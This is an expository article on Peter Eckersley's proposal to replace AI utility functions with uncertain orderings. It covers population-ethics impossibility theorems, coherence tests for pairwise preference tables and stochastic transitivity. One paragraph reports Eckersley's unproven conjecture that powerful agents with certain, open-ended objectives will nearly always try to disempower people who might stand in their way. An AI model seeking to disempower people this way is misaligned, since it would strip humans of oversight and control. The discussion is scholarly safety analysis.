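# Uncertain orderings and the learning of human values from comparisons

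## Why the correct ranking of outcomes may be unknown

An uncertain ordering is a function that takes two possible outcomes and returns the probability that the first is better than the second. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Partnership on AI, proposed it as a replacement for the utility function, the numerical score that designers usually give an AI system to maximise. A utility function ranks all outcomes in a single order. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argued that nobody knows the correct ranking for decisions about who will live, and how well, and that the objectives of high-stakes systems should represent this uncertainty. Part of the evidence comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people.

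The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz was the first to attempt the question, and Eckersley credits him as the inspiration. The philosopher Toby Ord contributed a detailed framing of the problem, and Amanda Askell, also a philosopher, presented an early version as a poster at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Eckersley's home page lists the finished paper under SafeAI 2019, a workshop on AI safety.

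Eckersley was thinking of systems whose whole job is to trade one person's welfare against another's, such as software that rations doctors' time and laboratory tests, risk scores used to weigh a defendant's years in prison against danger to the public, and autonomous weapons. He did not have in mind the stock example of a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. Cars will hardly ever foresee such a choice accurately without also having had the chance to avoid it. Public bodies already use formulas to make trades between people's welfare. Britain's National Health Service counts quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life saved, each weighted by how good that year is. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices a risk to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks. A program that used either formula would also adopt its ranking of outcomes.

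### Orderings, utility and credence

An outcome is a possible state of the world that someone could judge better or worse than another. Suppose a hospital can afford only one new programme: dialysis, hip replacements or vaccination. Each choice leads to an outcome, and a pairwise comparison determines which of two outcomes is better, or that they are equally good.

Comparisons form a total ordering if they rank every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. For example, ranking dialysis above hip surgery, hip surgery above vaccination, and dialysis above vaccination gives a total ordering of the three. A partial ordering also has no cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), a person cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, but she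 can rank both below a world that keeps the pyramids and the pandas. She may simply not know which loss she would prefer, in which case more thought would settle it, or there may be no common basis for comparing the two.

Circular preferences cause a different problem. The same entry describes a stamp collector who prefers a first stamp to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and who will always pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she likes better. A dealer can trade her each stamp in turn until she has the one she started with and is thirty cents poorer, and can then repeat the trades.

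A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, such as 7 for dialysis, 5 for hip operations and 2 for vaccination. Of any two different numbers one is larger, and if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. A system that maximises a utility function therefore has a total ordering of outcomes, even if nobody wanted one and the system stores no ranked list. Its scores determine how every pair of outcomes compares, including pairs that the designers never considered or could not have ranked.

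Such a system can still be uncertain about which outcome will occur. It may give a vaccine a 60% chance of working and average the utilities accordingly. But its scores cannot express doubt about which of two fully described outcomes is better. That requires a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that a claim is true. A doctor might have a credence of 0.7 that the dialysis outcome is better than the hip outcome. The 0.7 measures her confidence, not the size of the difference. She can have a credence of 0.99 that one outcome is better than another even if she thinks the improvement would be trivial.

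### Four principles that form a circle

The impossibility theorems of population ethics suggest that thinking harder may not always resolve uncertainty like the doctor's. In 1984 Derek Parfit set out the Mere Addition Paradox, in which a few harmless-looking judgements about populations contradict each other. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, rebuilt the paradox from weaker assumptions and proved that no ranking of populations satisfies four conditions at once.

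The conditions concern welfare, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. A life with positive welfare is worth living. Each condition applies only when the populations differ in nothing that matters except the number of people and their welfare.

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
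- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels, and any number of people at the highest. There is some larger number of people at the lowest level such that putting everyone from both groups on the middle level is at least as good.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal with every member better off than every member of the second, the first is better.
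- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding further people with positive welfare does not make things worse.

The Quality condition is meant to rule out the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

Three of the four worlds below come from Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). World 3 is an extra step that Arrhenius's theorem needs.

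| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| 2 | the same 1 million at level 101, plus 99 million at level 1 | 200 million |
| 3 | 100 million people at level 2 | 200 million |
| 4 | 100 million people at level 3 | 300 million |

In World 2, the million people from World 1 each gain one unit of welfare, and 99 million people with positive welfare join them. By Dominance Addition, World 2 is not worse than World 1. In World 3, the original million fall from 101 to 2 and the 99 million rise from 1 to 2, so everyone is equal and the total is unchanged. By Inequality Aversion, World 3 is at least as good as World 2. World 4 has the same number of people as World 3, but each is at 3 instead of 2, so it is better by Egalitarian Dominance. Quality makes the ranking circular, because it implies that World 1, where everyone is equally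 well off and very happy, is at least as good as World 4, where everyone has a life barely worth living.

World 1 is at least as good as World 4, World 4 is better than World 3, and World 3 is at least as good as World 2. Together, these judgements imply that World 1 is better than World 2, which contradicts Dominance Addition.

The figures of a million and 99 million might both be too small. Quality guarantees only that *some* very happy population is good enough, and Inequality Aversion only that *some* number of badly-off people is large enough. Arrhenius's proof avoids this problem by choosing the populations in order. It starts with a happy population that is good enough for Quality, adds as many people as Inequality Aversion then requires, and builds the remaining worlds to match. The contradiction therefore follows whatever the figures are.

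Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, shortens the proof to three lines and identifies Inequality Aversion as its weakest point. That condition is appealing partly because of the assumption that welfare comes in finely graded levels, with neighbouring levels differing by about the benefit of one gram of chocolate. Someone who thinks that excellent lives have a kind of value that no number of small gains can match won't grant that 99 million gains of one unit, or any number of them, make up for a million such losses. That person can accept that the theorem is valid without finding it paradoxical.

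Leaving a few pairs of outcomes unranked does not completely solve the problem. The proof relies on transitivity (if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third), but it does not assume that every pair has a ranking. Arrhenius makes this explicit in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), which defines the orderings under study as "not necessarily complete". Giving up transitivity blocks the contradiction but creates another problem, which Arrhenius describes in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022). If each outcome is worse than the next in a cycle, none is at least as good as all the others, so a morality that requires such an outcome makes every available act wrong. He also shows how to prove the impossibility results without transitivity.

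The population theorem raises a problem even for a single person who finds all four conditions convincing, so the problem does not depend on people disagreeing. The economist Kenneth Arrow's more famous impossibility theorem, by contrast, concerns procedures for deriving one social ordering from many people's preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

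### Five responses

Eckersley considers five ways for the designer of an AI system to react. The least demanding, which he calls small-scale evasion, is to dismiss the problem because the AI systems of 2019 made small changes to the world and did not choose between populations of millions. Eckersley answers that the tensions behind the theorems, between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering, already occur in the decisions of bureaucracies and decision-support software. A series of small choices can add up to something its makers would have refused as a single choice, and he worries most about tools that staff are too slow to question. Some practical questions may still avoid these tensions. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the actual facts about the climate, every theory of population ethics recommends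 the same policy. That would be good news for climate policy, but it would not show whether the theories agree about a hospital's decisions.

In value learning, people guide the system, for instance by choosing between pairs of outcomes, and a neural network fits an objective to their choices, so nobody writes down the utility function. Eckersley thinks this is a promising direction, but says it does not avoid the theorems as long as the system learns a utility function or some other total ordering. The theorem covers every total ordering, whatever its source. If the learned scores of the four worlds are u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, the conditions require u₂ ≥ u₁, u₃ ≥ u₂, u₄ > u₃ and u₁ ≥ u₄. No four numbers satisfy all of these, regardless of the amount of training data.

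He adds that the supervisors' own choices will reflect the conflict. Someone asked to compare each neighbouring pair of worlds may well give answers that form a cycle, because a different consideration stands out each time: the extra people in one pair, equality in another, the loss of excellent lives in a third. Cycles can also arise in everyday choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box has a more attractive red ball than the second, the second a more attractive green ball than the third, and the third a more attractive blue ball than the first. Within each pair, the other two colours look equally good. So the buyer prefers the first box to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

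Eckersley reports no experiment on how often supervisors' answers form a cycle, so this part of his argument depends on how strongly the four conditions appeal to ordinary judges. The part about scores doesn't need such evidence, because even perfectly consistent supervisors would train a total ordering that violates at least one condition. He also objects that some existing methods let a person answer that she doesn't know or is indifferent, then treat the answer as no information or as a sign that the two options are about equally good. Neither interpretation fits someone who is torn between aims that she cannot trade off against each other.

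Eckersley calls the third response theory normalization, the search for a better formula to balance the competing aims. The simplest formula uses a fixed exchange rate, and it fails easily. Suppose a designer scores each world by its total welfare plus 8 billion times its average welfare, so that the two terms count equally for a world of 8 billion people. In a world of 800 billion, the total term is a hundred times larger than the average term, which then barely affects the score. More elaborate schemes, such as an imagined parliament in which ethical theories vote, have their own version of the exchange-rate problem. Eckersley notes that any formula that lets value grow without limit as total welfare grows eventually leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

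His fourth response is to accept one of the unwelcome results, and it has able defenders. Huemer treats the worlds in the table as a proof rather than a paradox. World 2 is better than World 1, because every original inhabitant gains and every newcomer has a life worth having. World 4 is better than World 2, because it has more total welfare, a higher average, and perfect equality. Hence World 4 is better than World 1. Each step looks close to undeniable, and Huemer gives reasons to distrust the single intuition that opposes the conclusion. People who compare Worlds 1 and 4 tend to imagine which one they would like to live in, which ignores how many others get to live at all. They also have trouble imagining the difference between one huge number and another.

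In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), Tännsjö suggests describing the choice differently. In the happy world, one last generation uses up everything and sentient life on Earth then ends. In the crowded world, modest lives continue for millions of years. He thinks many people will then lose the sense that the happy world is better. He also suspects that a life barely worth living may be much like an ordinary one.

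Huemer's argument is a serious one. If he is right, Quality is false, and a utility function equal to total welfare satisfies the other three conditions. But Arrhenius (2011) replaces Quality with a condition that is harder to give up, and derives a contradiction from it and a partly different set of principles. The new condition rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population made up of any number of terrible lives, plus enough lives barely worth living, is better than a population of very happy people. Someone who fully accepts total welfare stays consistent, but has to accept this conclusion too. Giving up Quality therefore doesn't allow someone to keep the rest of their common-sense intuitions.

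Eckersley argues, without trying to refute Huemer, that with so much uncertainty and no political consensus, it would be irresponsible at present to write any one of the unwelcome results into a machine. Later literature also shows this disagreement. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 authors, including Ord and Tännsjö. Some of them believe that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, some are unsure, and some argue that it makes no sense.

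Eckersley prefers to treat the impossibility as a form of uncertainty and to put that uncertainty into the objective itself. The uncertainty he means is about which population is better, not about which population an act will produce. *Population Ethics under Risk* concludes that allowing for the second kind does not remove the impossibility results. With an uncertain objective, the designer no longer has to pick one principle to discard. A reader whom Huemer has mostly convinced can give the Repugnant Conclusion a credence of 0.8 and keep 0.2 for the possibility that Huemer is wrong. The system will still violate each principle some of the time, but it will not systematically sacrifice the same one, and Eckersley thinks this is closer to how wise and cautious people handle a dilemma.

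He has a further motive, which rests on two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower everyone who might get in the way. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will do this only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither, but the case for uncertain objectives does not depend on them.

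Eckersley gives two ways to represent the uncertainty. With a partial ordering, the system can rank one outcome above another, rank them equally, or leave the pair unranked. With a probability for each pair, it can assign, for example, a 70% chance that one outcome is better and a 30% chance that the other is.

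## A probability for every pair of outcomes

Eckersley writes an uncertain ordering as a function Z of two outcomes:

Z(a, b) = P(a is better than b, given the evidence k)

The evidence k covers whatever bears on the comparison, philosophical arguments as well as practical facts, so Z can change when a new argument turns up even if nothing else in the world does. Whatever probability a does not get goes to b:

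Z(b, a) = 1 − Z(a, b)

That rule doesn't allow a separate probability that two outcomes are equally good. For simplicity, Eckersley sets Z to 0.5 when they seem exactly equal, which makes 0.5 ambiguous. A doctor comparing two programmes gives 0.5 if she is sure they would do equal good, if she has no idea which is better, or if she is torn between two equally credible theories that rank them in opposite ways.

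Z(b, a) follows from Z(a, b), so Z amounts to a table with one independent entry per pair, or n(n − 1)/2 entries for n outcomes. Three outcomes need three entries, and ten need 45.

### From orderings to pairs

Let A, B and C be the outcomes of spending the hospital's money on dialysis, hip replacements and vaccination. Suppose someone thinks the correct ordering is A-B-C (best first) with probability 0.5, B-C-A with probability 0.3 and C-A-B with probability 0.2. To find Z for a pair, she adds the probabilities of the orderings that put the first outcome above the second.

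| Ordering | Probability | A better than B? | B better than C? | A better than C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| B-C-A | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| C-A-B | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| Value of Z | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Her probabilities are consistent, even though A is probably better than B, B is very probably better than C, and A has only an even chance of being better than C. Each of the three rankings is free of cycles. The 0.5 reflects uncertainty rather than a tie, because no ranking she takes seriously puts A and C level.

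Computing a table from a distribution over orderings takes only addition, but telling whether a given table comes from any such distribution is much harder. A table is coherent if all its entries follow from one probability distribution over total orderings. Coherence matters in practice because a neural network that learns from pairwise judgements outputs the entries directly, with no distribution over orderings behind them. Eckersley points out that these outputs may contradict each other, and that nobody could then read them as probabilities about a well-defined ordering.

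Psychologists, economists and voting theorists have worked on the same question since the 1950s, though they usually interpret the numbers differently. In *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders*, Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta (2024) treat each entry as the share of voters who prefer one candidate to another, and ask whether voters with ordinary rankings could have produced the whole table. Psychologists often use the entry for how often one person picks an option over repeated trials. The mathematics is the same in every case, because weights that add up to 1 obey the same arithmetic whether they describe voters, a person's changing moods or degrees of belief.

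### The triangle inequality

Take any ordering in which A is better than C. If B is below A in it, then A is better than B. If B is above A, then B is also above C, so B is better than C. Either way, at least one of the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" is true. The probability that at least one of two claims is true can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so

Z(A, C) ≤ Z(A, B) + Z(B, C)

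This is the triangle inequality, named after the rule in geometry that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. It holds for any three outcomes in a coherent table, however many outcomes the table includes.

The rule is easier to use in a circular form. Replacing Z(A, C) by 1 − Z(C, A) gives Z(A, B) + Z(B, C) + Z(C, A) ≥ 1. The same argument round the circle in the opposite direction shows that the sum is at most 2. So

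1 ≤ Z(A, B) + Z(B, C) + Z(C, A) ≤ 2

We can also see this directly. The three terms are the probabilities of three claims: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every ordering makes one or two of these claims true, because making all three true or all three false would create a cycle. The sum of the probabilities is the average number of true claims, so it lies between 1 and 2.

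Suppose a system reports 0.9 for each of the three claims. They add up to 2.7, so no distribution over orderings could have produced them, and the system is wrong about at least one pair whatever the truth about value may be. With 2/3 for each claim the sum is exactly 2, and the table passes. The distribution behind it is an example that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, with probability one third each on A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each claim is true in two of the three orderings. A coherent table can therefore make every outcome probably worse than some other outcome, all the way round a circle. It just can't be very confident about it: for a circle of three, 2/3 is the highest value that all the claims can share. (Eckersley extends this limit to circles of any length.)

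For three outcomes, passing this test is also enough to make a table coherent. The numbers Z(A, B), Z(B, C) and Z(C, A) are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. At each of the cube's eight corners, every comparison is certain. Six corners correspond to the six orderings of A, B and C, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are cycles. A distribution over orderings gives a weighted average of the six ordering corners. These averages fill the part of the cube where the coordinates sum to between 1 and 2, which leaves out a pyramid at each cyclic corner. Each pyramid takes up a sixth of the cube, so two thirds of all possible tables for three outcomes are coherent.

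Condorcet's table is in the middle of the face where the sum is 2. The hospital table is on the same face, since 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026), which is about finding a few rankings that together explain a table of pairwise preferences, writes the same two limits in a different form: 0 ≤ Z(A, B) − Z(A, C) + Z(B, C) ≤ 1.

### Six outcomes and more

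*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that a table with up to five outcomes is coherent if its entries lie between 0 and 1 and every set of three outcomes passes the same test. With six outcomes, a table can meet both conditions and still be incoherent.

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, gives a table of six outcomes that shows the failure, adapted from a 1983 example by de Souza. In a slightly simpler version, outcomes D, E and F have partners d, e and f. D is certainly better than e and f, E than d and f, and F than d and e. Every other pair gets 0.5, including each outcome and its own partner.

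No set of three outcomes breaks the triangle inequality. The entries are all 0, 0.5 or 1, so the three probabilities around a circle could add up to more than 2 only if at least two of them were 1. One outcome would then be certainly better than a second, and the second certainly better than a third. No outcome can be the second one, because D, E and F never certainly lose, and d, e and f never certainly win. Sums below 1 are impossible for the same reason.

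Yet no distribution over orderings produces this table. Suppose some ordering with positive probability put d above D and also e above E. It must also put E above d and D above e, since those comparisons are certain. Then E is above d, d is above D, D is above e, and e is above E, which is a cycle. The same thing happens with any two of the partners, so at most one of the claims "d is better than D", "e is better than E" and "f is better than F" can be true. Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 1, but in the table they add up to 1.5.

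This test works like the circle test but uses more claims. There are nine, including the six certain comparisons. No ordering makes more than seven of them true, but their probabilities in the table add up to 7.5. Mathematicians call tests of this type fence inequalities. *Weighted graphs defining facets* (2008) credits their discovery to Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt and, independently, to Cohen and Falmagne.

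The cube with two corners missing generalizes to any number of outcomes. If we fix which outcome in each pair comes first, we can write an ordering as a list of 1s and 0s, with a 1 wherever the first outcome is better. This makes each ordering a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The weighted averages of these points form a flat-sided solid called the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is a polygon or polyhedron in any number of dimensions). Its corners are the orderings, and a table is coherent exactly when it is a point of this solid. Each face gives one inequality that every coherent table must satisfy, so a complete test for coherence needs as many inequalities as the solid has faces.

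*Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) collects the known totals, shown in the last column below. The third column counts only the triangle inequalities and the requirement that entries lie between 0 and 1.

| Outcomes | Orderings | Triangle inequalities and 0-to-1 limits | Inequalities for a complete test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
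| 6 | 720 | 70 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 112 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 168 | at least 488,602,996 |

A short rule that covers every number of outcomes would be very useful, but Totschnig and colleagues describe finding one as a problem still open after more than 60 years. Doignon and Rexhep explain why a short list of inequalities is unlikely. If the length of the list grew only as fast as some fixed power of the number of outcomes, then P would equal NP, which few computer scientists expect. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

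Eckersley's convention about ties keeps these numbers smaller. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) also considers orderings that allow ties. Five outcomes have 541 such orderings, compared with 120 without ties, and the corresponding solid has more than 75,000 faces instead of 40. Tied outcomes are still coherent under Eckersley's convention. If A and C are tied and both are better than B, Z has the same values as it would with an even split between A-C-B and C-A-B.

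### Testing a table by computer

To test a particular table, we can search for a probability distribution over orderings that reproduces it, without listing all the inequalities. A direct search is difficult because 35 outcomes have about 10^40 orderings. Davis-Stober and colleagues reduce the size of the problem with a network in which each node is a set of outcomes and each step adds one outcome to the set. Every route from the empty set to the full set adds the outcomes one at a time, from worst to best, so each route is an ordering. Splitting one unit of flow among the routes, in any proportions, is then the same as spreading probability over the orderings. Z(a, b) is the total flow on the steps that add a to a set already containing b. The network for 35 outcomes is still large, with about 34 billion sets, but that is far fewer than the number of orderings.

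Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, use this network in a program that runs on an ordinary graphics card. The program took 12 minutes to find how far one incoherent table of 35 options was from the nearest coherent one, while older methods took more than two days. On a harder table of the same size, it took about two hours, and the older methods had not finished after a week. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every table would imply P = NP. Memory limits the program to 35 options.

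A function that compares arbitrary states of the world has far more than 35 inputs, so its designer can test only samples. One triple that breaks the inequality proves incoherence, but a large sample of triples that all pass is weaker evidence of coherence, because the problem may lie in a set of six states.

Some evidence suggests that language models' choices aren't automatically coherent. Chang and colleagues asked two models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose from menus of Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus, drawn from 18 watches, included every pair, every set of three and a sample of larger sets. Each model chose 2,000 times from each menu. Neither model's choices fit any distribution over rankings, although DeepSeek's came closer. Most of the menus offered more than two watches, so the result doesn't show that the pairwise choices alone would fail to fit one.

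One way to grade a failure of coherence is by distance from the nearest coherent table. Totschnig and colleagues propose another, which uses partial orderings. Any table fits some group of voters if the voters may leave pairs unranked and answer either way when asked about them. Suppose a table gives probability 1 to A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A voter who ranks A above B and leaves C unranked against both could give those answers, though no voter with a total ordering could. The measure is the largest number of candidates that any voter must leave unranked against each other, and a smaller number means the table is closer to coherence. It is 1 for a coherent table and 2 for this one. This measure is hard to compute too.

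### What Eckersley's bounds establish

Eckersley applies the triangle inequality repeatedly to get limits for a chain of outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Call 1 − Z(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) the doubt about a step. Then

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ Z(x₁, xₙ) ≤ Z(x₁, x₂) + Z(x₂, x₃) + … + Z(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Suppose a system compares the four worlds that illustrate Arrhenius's theorem. It has a credence of 0.9 that World 4 is better than World 3, the same credence that World 3 is better than World 2, and the same again that World 2 is better than World 1. The three doubts of 0.1 add up to 0.3, so it must have a credence of at least 0.7 that World 4, with its 100 million lives barely worth living, is better than World 1. It can't be confident in all three comparisons and also confident that this conclusion is false.

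These limits are necessary for coherence but not sufficient. Necessity is enough for Eckersley's theorem about how much uncertainty a set of conflicting principles forces on Z, because whatever follows from the limits is true of every coherent table. But the limits are consequences of the triangle inequality, so the table with D, E, F and their partners satisfies all of them and is still incoherent. A developer who used them to check a trained function would catch many contradictions and miss others.

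### Random utilities

In a random utility model, each outcome's utility varies at random, and Z(a, b) is the probability that a's utility is higher than b's. The model assumes that the probability that two different outcomes have equal utilities is zero. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, showed that a table is coherent exactly when a random utility model can produce it.

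Every draw of utilities ranks the outcomes, so random utilities produce random orderings. Conversely, we can turn a distribution over orderings into random utilities by replacing each ordering with numbers that have the same order. In the hospital example, the utilities of A, B and C would be 3, 2 and 1 with probability 0.5; 1, 3 and 2 with probability 0.3; and 2, 1 and 3 with probability 0.2.

Block and Marschak's result makes Eckersley's proposal look less like a break with utility functions than the subtitle's phrase "why your AGI should not have a utility function" suggests. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) In its pairwise probabilities, a system with a coherent Z behaves like one that has many utility functions and doesn't know which is right. The sizes of the utilities are arbitrary, though, so changing 3, 2 and 1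 to 300, 2 and 1 leaves every entry of Z the same.

### Stochastic transitivity

Coherence is easy to confuse with weak stochastic transitivity, a better-known condition. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if Z(a, b) and Z(b, c) are both at least 0.5, then Z(a, c) is too. Roughly, if a is probably better than b and b is probably better than c, then a is probably better than c. Psychologists have often used this condition to test whether people's preferences are transitive.

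Neither condition implies the other. Condorcet's table is coherent, but its cycle of 2/3 probabilities violates weak stochastic transitivity. The hospital table also violates it. C has an even chance against A, and A has a 0.7 chance against B, so the condition requires C to have at least an even chance against B, but C's chance is 0.2.

For the opposite case, let Z(A, B) and Z(B, C) both be 0.95 and let Z(A, C) be 0.51. He and Natenzon use these figures to show how easy it is to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The figures satisfy it but are far from coherent. "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" each have a 0.05 chance of being false, so the chance that both are true is at least 0.90. Whenever both are true, A is better than C, so Z(A, C) must also be at least 0.90. The circular sum, 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.49 = 2.39, also exceeds the limit of 2.

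Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which side of 0.5 each entry falls, so it treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends giving it up as a model of transitive preferences, partly for this reason. The paper's more serious objection is that the condition does not distinguish someone whose preferences are cyclic from someone who has different preferences at different times, none of them cyclic. This objection also applies to credences. Someone with Condorcet's table is unsure which ordering is right, but every ordering she considers possible is free of cycles, whereas someone with the table of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 has made an error.

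One stricter version, strong stochastic transitivity, requires Z(a, c) to be at least as high as the larger of Z(a, b) and Z(b, c) when both are at least 0.5. He and Natenzon retell an example from the statistician L. J. Savage that makes this requirement look unreasonable. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would certainly take the bicycle with the bell over the one without, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

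Similarly, someone evenly torn between dialysis and vaccination has no reason to become certain that dialysis is better just because the clinic would also have slightly better chairs. Coherence allows her any credence from 0.5 to 1 that the improved dialysis programme is better than vaccination. This matters when choosing a learning method, because a model has to obey the strong condition if it gives each option a single score and its choice probabilities depend only on the difference between scores.

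Moderate stochastic transitivity, the version that He and Natenzon study, roughly requires that Z(a, c) be at least as high as the smaller of Z(a, b) and Z(b, c). If both are 0.95, Z(a, c) must be at least 0.95, whereas coherence requires only 0.90. The condition implies the triangle inequality, so it guarantees coherence for up to five outcomes, but not for more. In He and Natenzon's version of the six-outcome table, the entries of 0.5 are raised or lowered slightly. That is enough to satisfy the moderate condition, but still no distribution over orderings produces the table.

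### What Z leaves out

Even a coherent Z usually doesn't determine the distribution over orderings that produced it. Suppose one person has no idea how to rank A, B and C, and gives each of the six orderings a probability of 1/6. Another is torn between two opposed theories, and gives probability 0.5 to A-B-C and 0.5 to C-B-A. Every entry of Z is 0.5 for both people, even though the second is certain that B ranks in the middle and the first gives that a probability of only 1/3.

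| | Six orderings at 1/6 each | A-B-C and C-B-A at 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Z(A, B), Z(B, C), Z(A, C) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Probability that A is best | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability that B is best | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability that C is best | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The person who is torn between theories is certain that B is neither the best outcome nor the worst, so for her it is a compromise. Nothing in Z distinguishes B from a complete unknown. An even split between B-A-C and C-A-B also gives this table, but B then has probability 1/2 of being best. A table of 0.5s is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 1/2 that B is best.

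With three outcomes, Z does determine the difference between an outcome's chance of being best and its chance of being worst. For B, this difference is Z(B, A) + Z(B, C) − 1. It is zero in all three distributions, because B's chances of being best and worst are both 1/3, both 0, or both 1/2.

Z cannot hold all the information in a distribution over orderings because it has too few entries. With three outcomes, the distribution covers six orderings and has five free numbers, since the probabilities sum to one, while Z has only three entries. With five outcomes, the distribution has 119 free numbers and Z has ten entries. *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope* (2026) calculates the probability that an outcome is best by adding the probabilities of all the orderings that put it first, which requires the full distribution.

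The hospital table is an exception. Its circular sum is exactly 2, so every ordering with positive probability must make exactly two of the three circular claims true, and only A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do that. Of these, only A-B-C ranks A above C, so its probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Likewise, B-C-A has probability 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and C-A-B has probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A is therefore best with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2.

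Z also omits how the comparisons are correlated. Suppose a system with the hospital table answered each of the three pairwise questions by a separate random draw, using the probabilities in the table. Its answers would form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. It would therefore contradict itself 31% of the time, although no ordering behind the table contains a cycle. It would never contradict itself if it drew one whole ordering and answered all three questions from that, but this requires the distribution over orderings. One of the decision rules that Eckersley suggests, taking the action most likely to be best, also usually requires more information than Z contains.

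## How much uncertainty conflicting principles force

Arrhenius's four conditions rank four worlds in a cycle, from World 1 to World 4 (Quality), to World 3 (Egalitarian Dominance), to World 2 (Inequality Aversion) and back to World 1 (Dominance Addition). A cyclic impossibility theorem is a proof that certain principles can't all hold because together they rank outcomes in such a cycle. Eckersley derives a minimum amount of uncertainty from any such theorem, first for partial orderings and then for uncertain orderings.

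### Leaving pairs unranked

A partial ordering can leave a pair unranked, which neither satisfies nor violates a principle about that pair. Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction. His first theorem shows that unless the ordering violates some principle outright, it must leave at least two uncertain, so leaving only one pair unranked and satisfying every other principle cannot avoid the circle.

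Suppose that only Quality is uncertain, so Worlds 1 and 4 are unranked. The other three conditions still form a chain of rankings from World 4 down to World 1, so by transitivity World 4 is better than World 1. This contradicts the assumption that the two are unranked. The same argument works for any single principle and a circle of any length, because the remaining steps always connect the two outcomes that were supposed to be unranked.

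Two uncertain principles are enough, because two gaps split the circle into two chains. But this leaves other pairs unranked too. If Quality and Inequality Aversion are both uncertain, one chain has World 4 above World 3 and the other has World 2 at least as good as World 1. Any ranking between the chains would bring back one of the missing comparisons. For instance, if World 3 were at least as good as World 1, World 4 would be better than World 1. So four of the six pairs, those with one world from each chain, must stay unranked. In general, chains of k and m outcomes leave k × m pairs unranked. For four worlds the minimum is three pairs, when one world is unranked against all the others.

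Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, credit the same result to Toby Handfield, whose *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013) predates Eckersley's paper. Arrhenius had also considered a person who says that moral theory gives no answer about any part of the circle. Eckersley remarks that this position involves much more uncertainty than the logic requires, although two uncertain principles already remove at least half of the comparisons among the four worlds.

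### The 1/n limit

In an uncertain ordering, a principle that requires x to be better than y has a violation probability of 1 − Z(x, y). Suppose the principles rank each of n outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ above the next, and xₙ above x₁. By Eckersley's second theorem, the n violation probabilities can't all be below 1/n. With four outcomes, at least one of the four rankings has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

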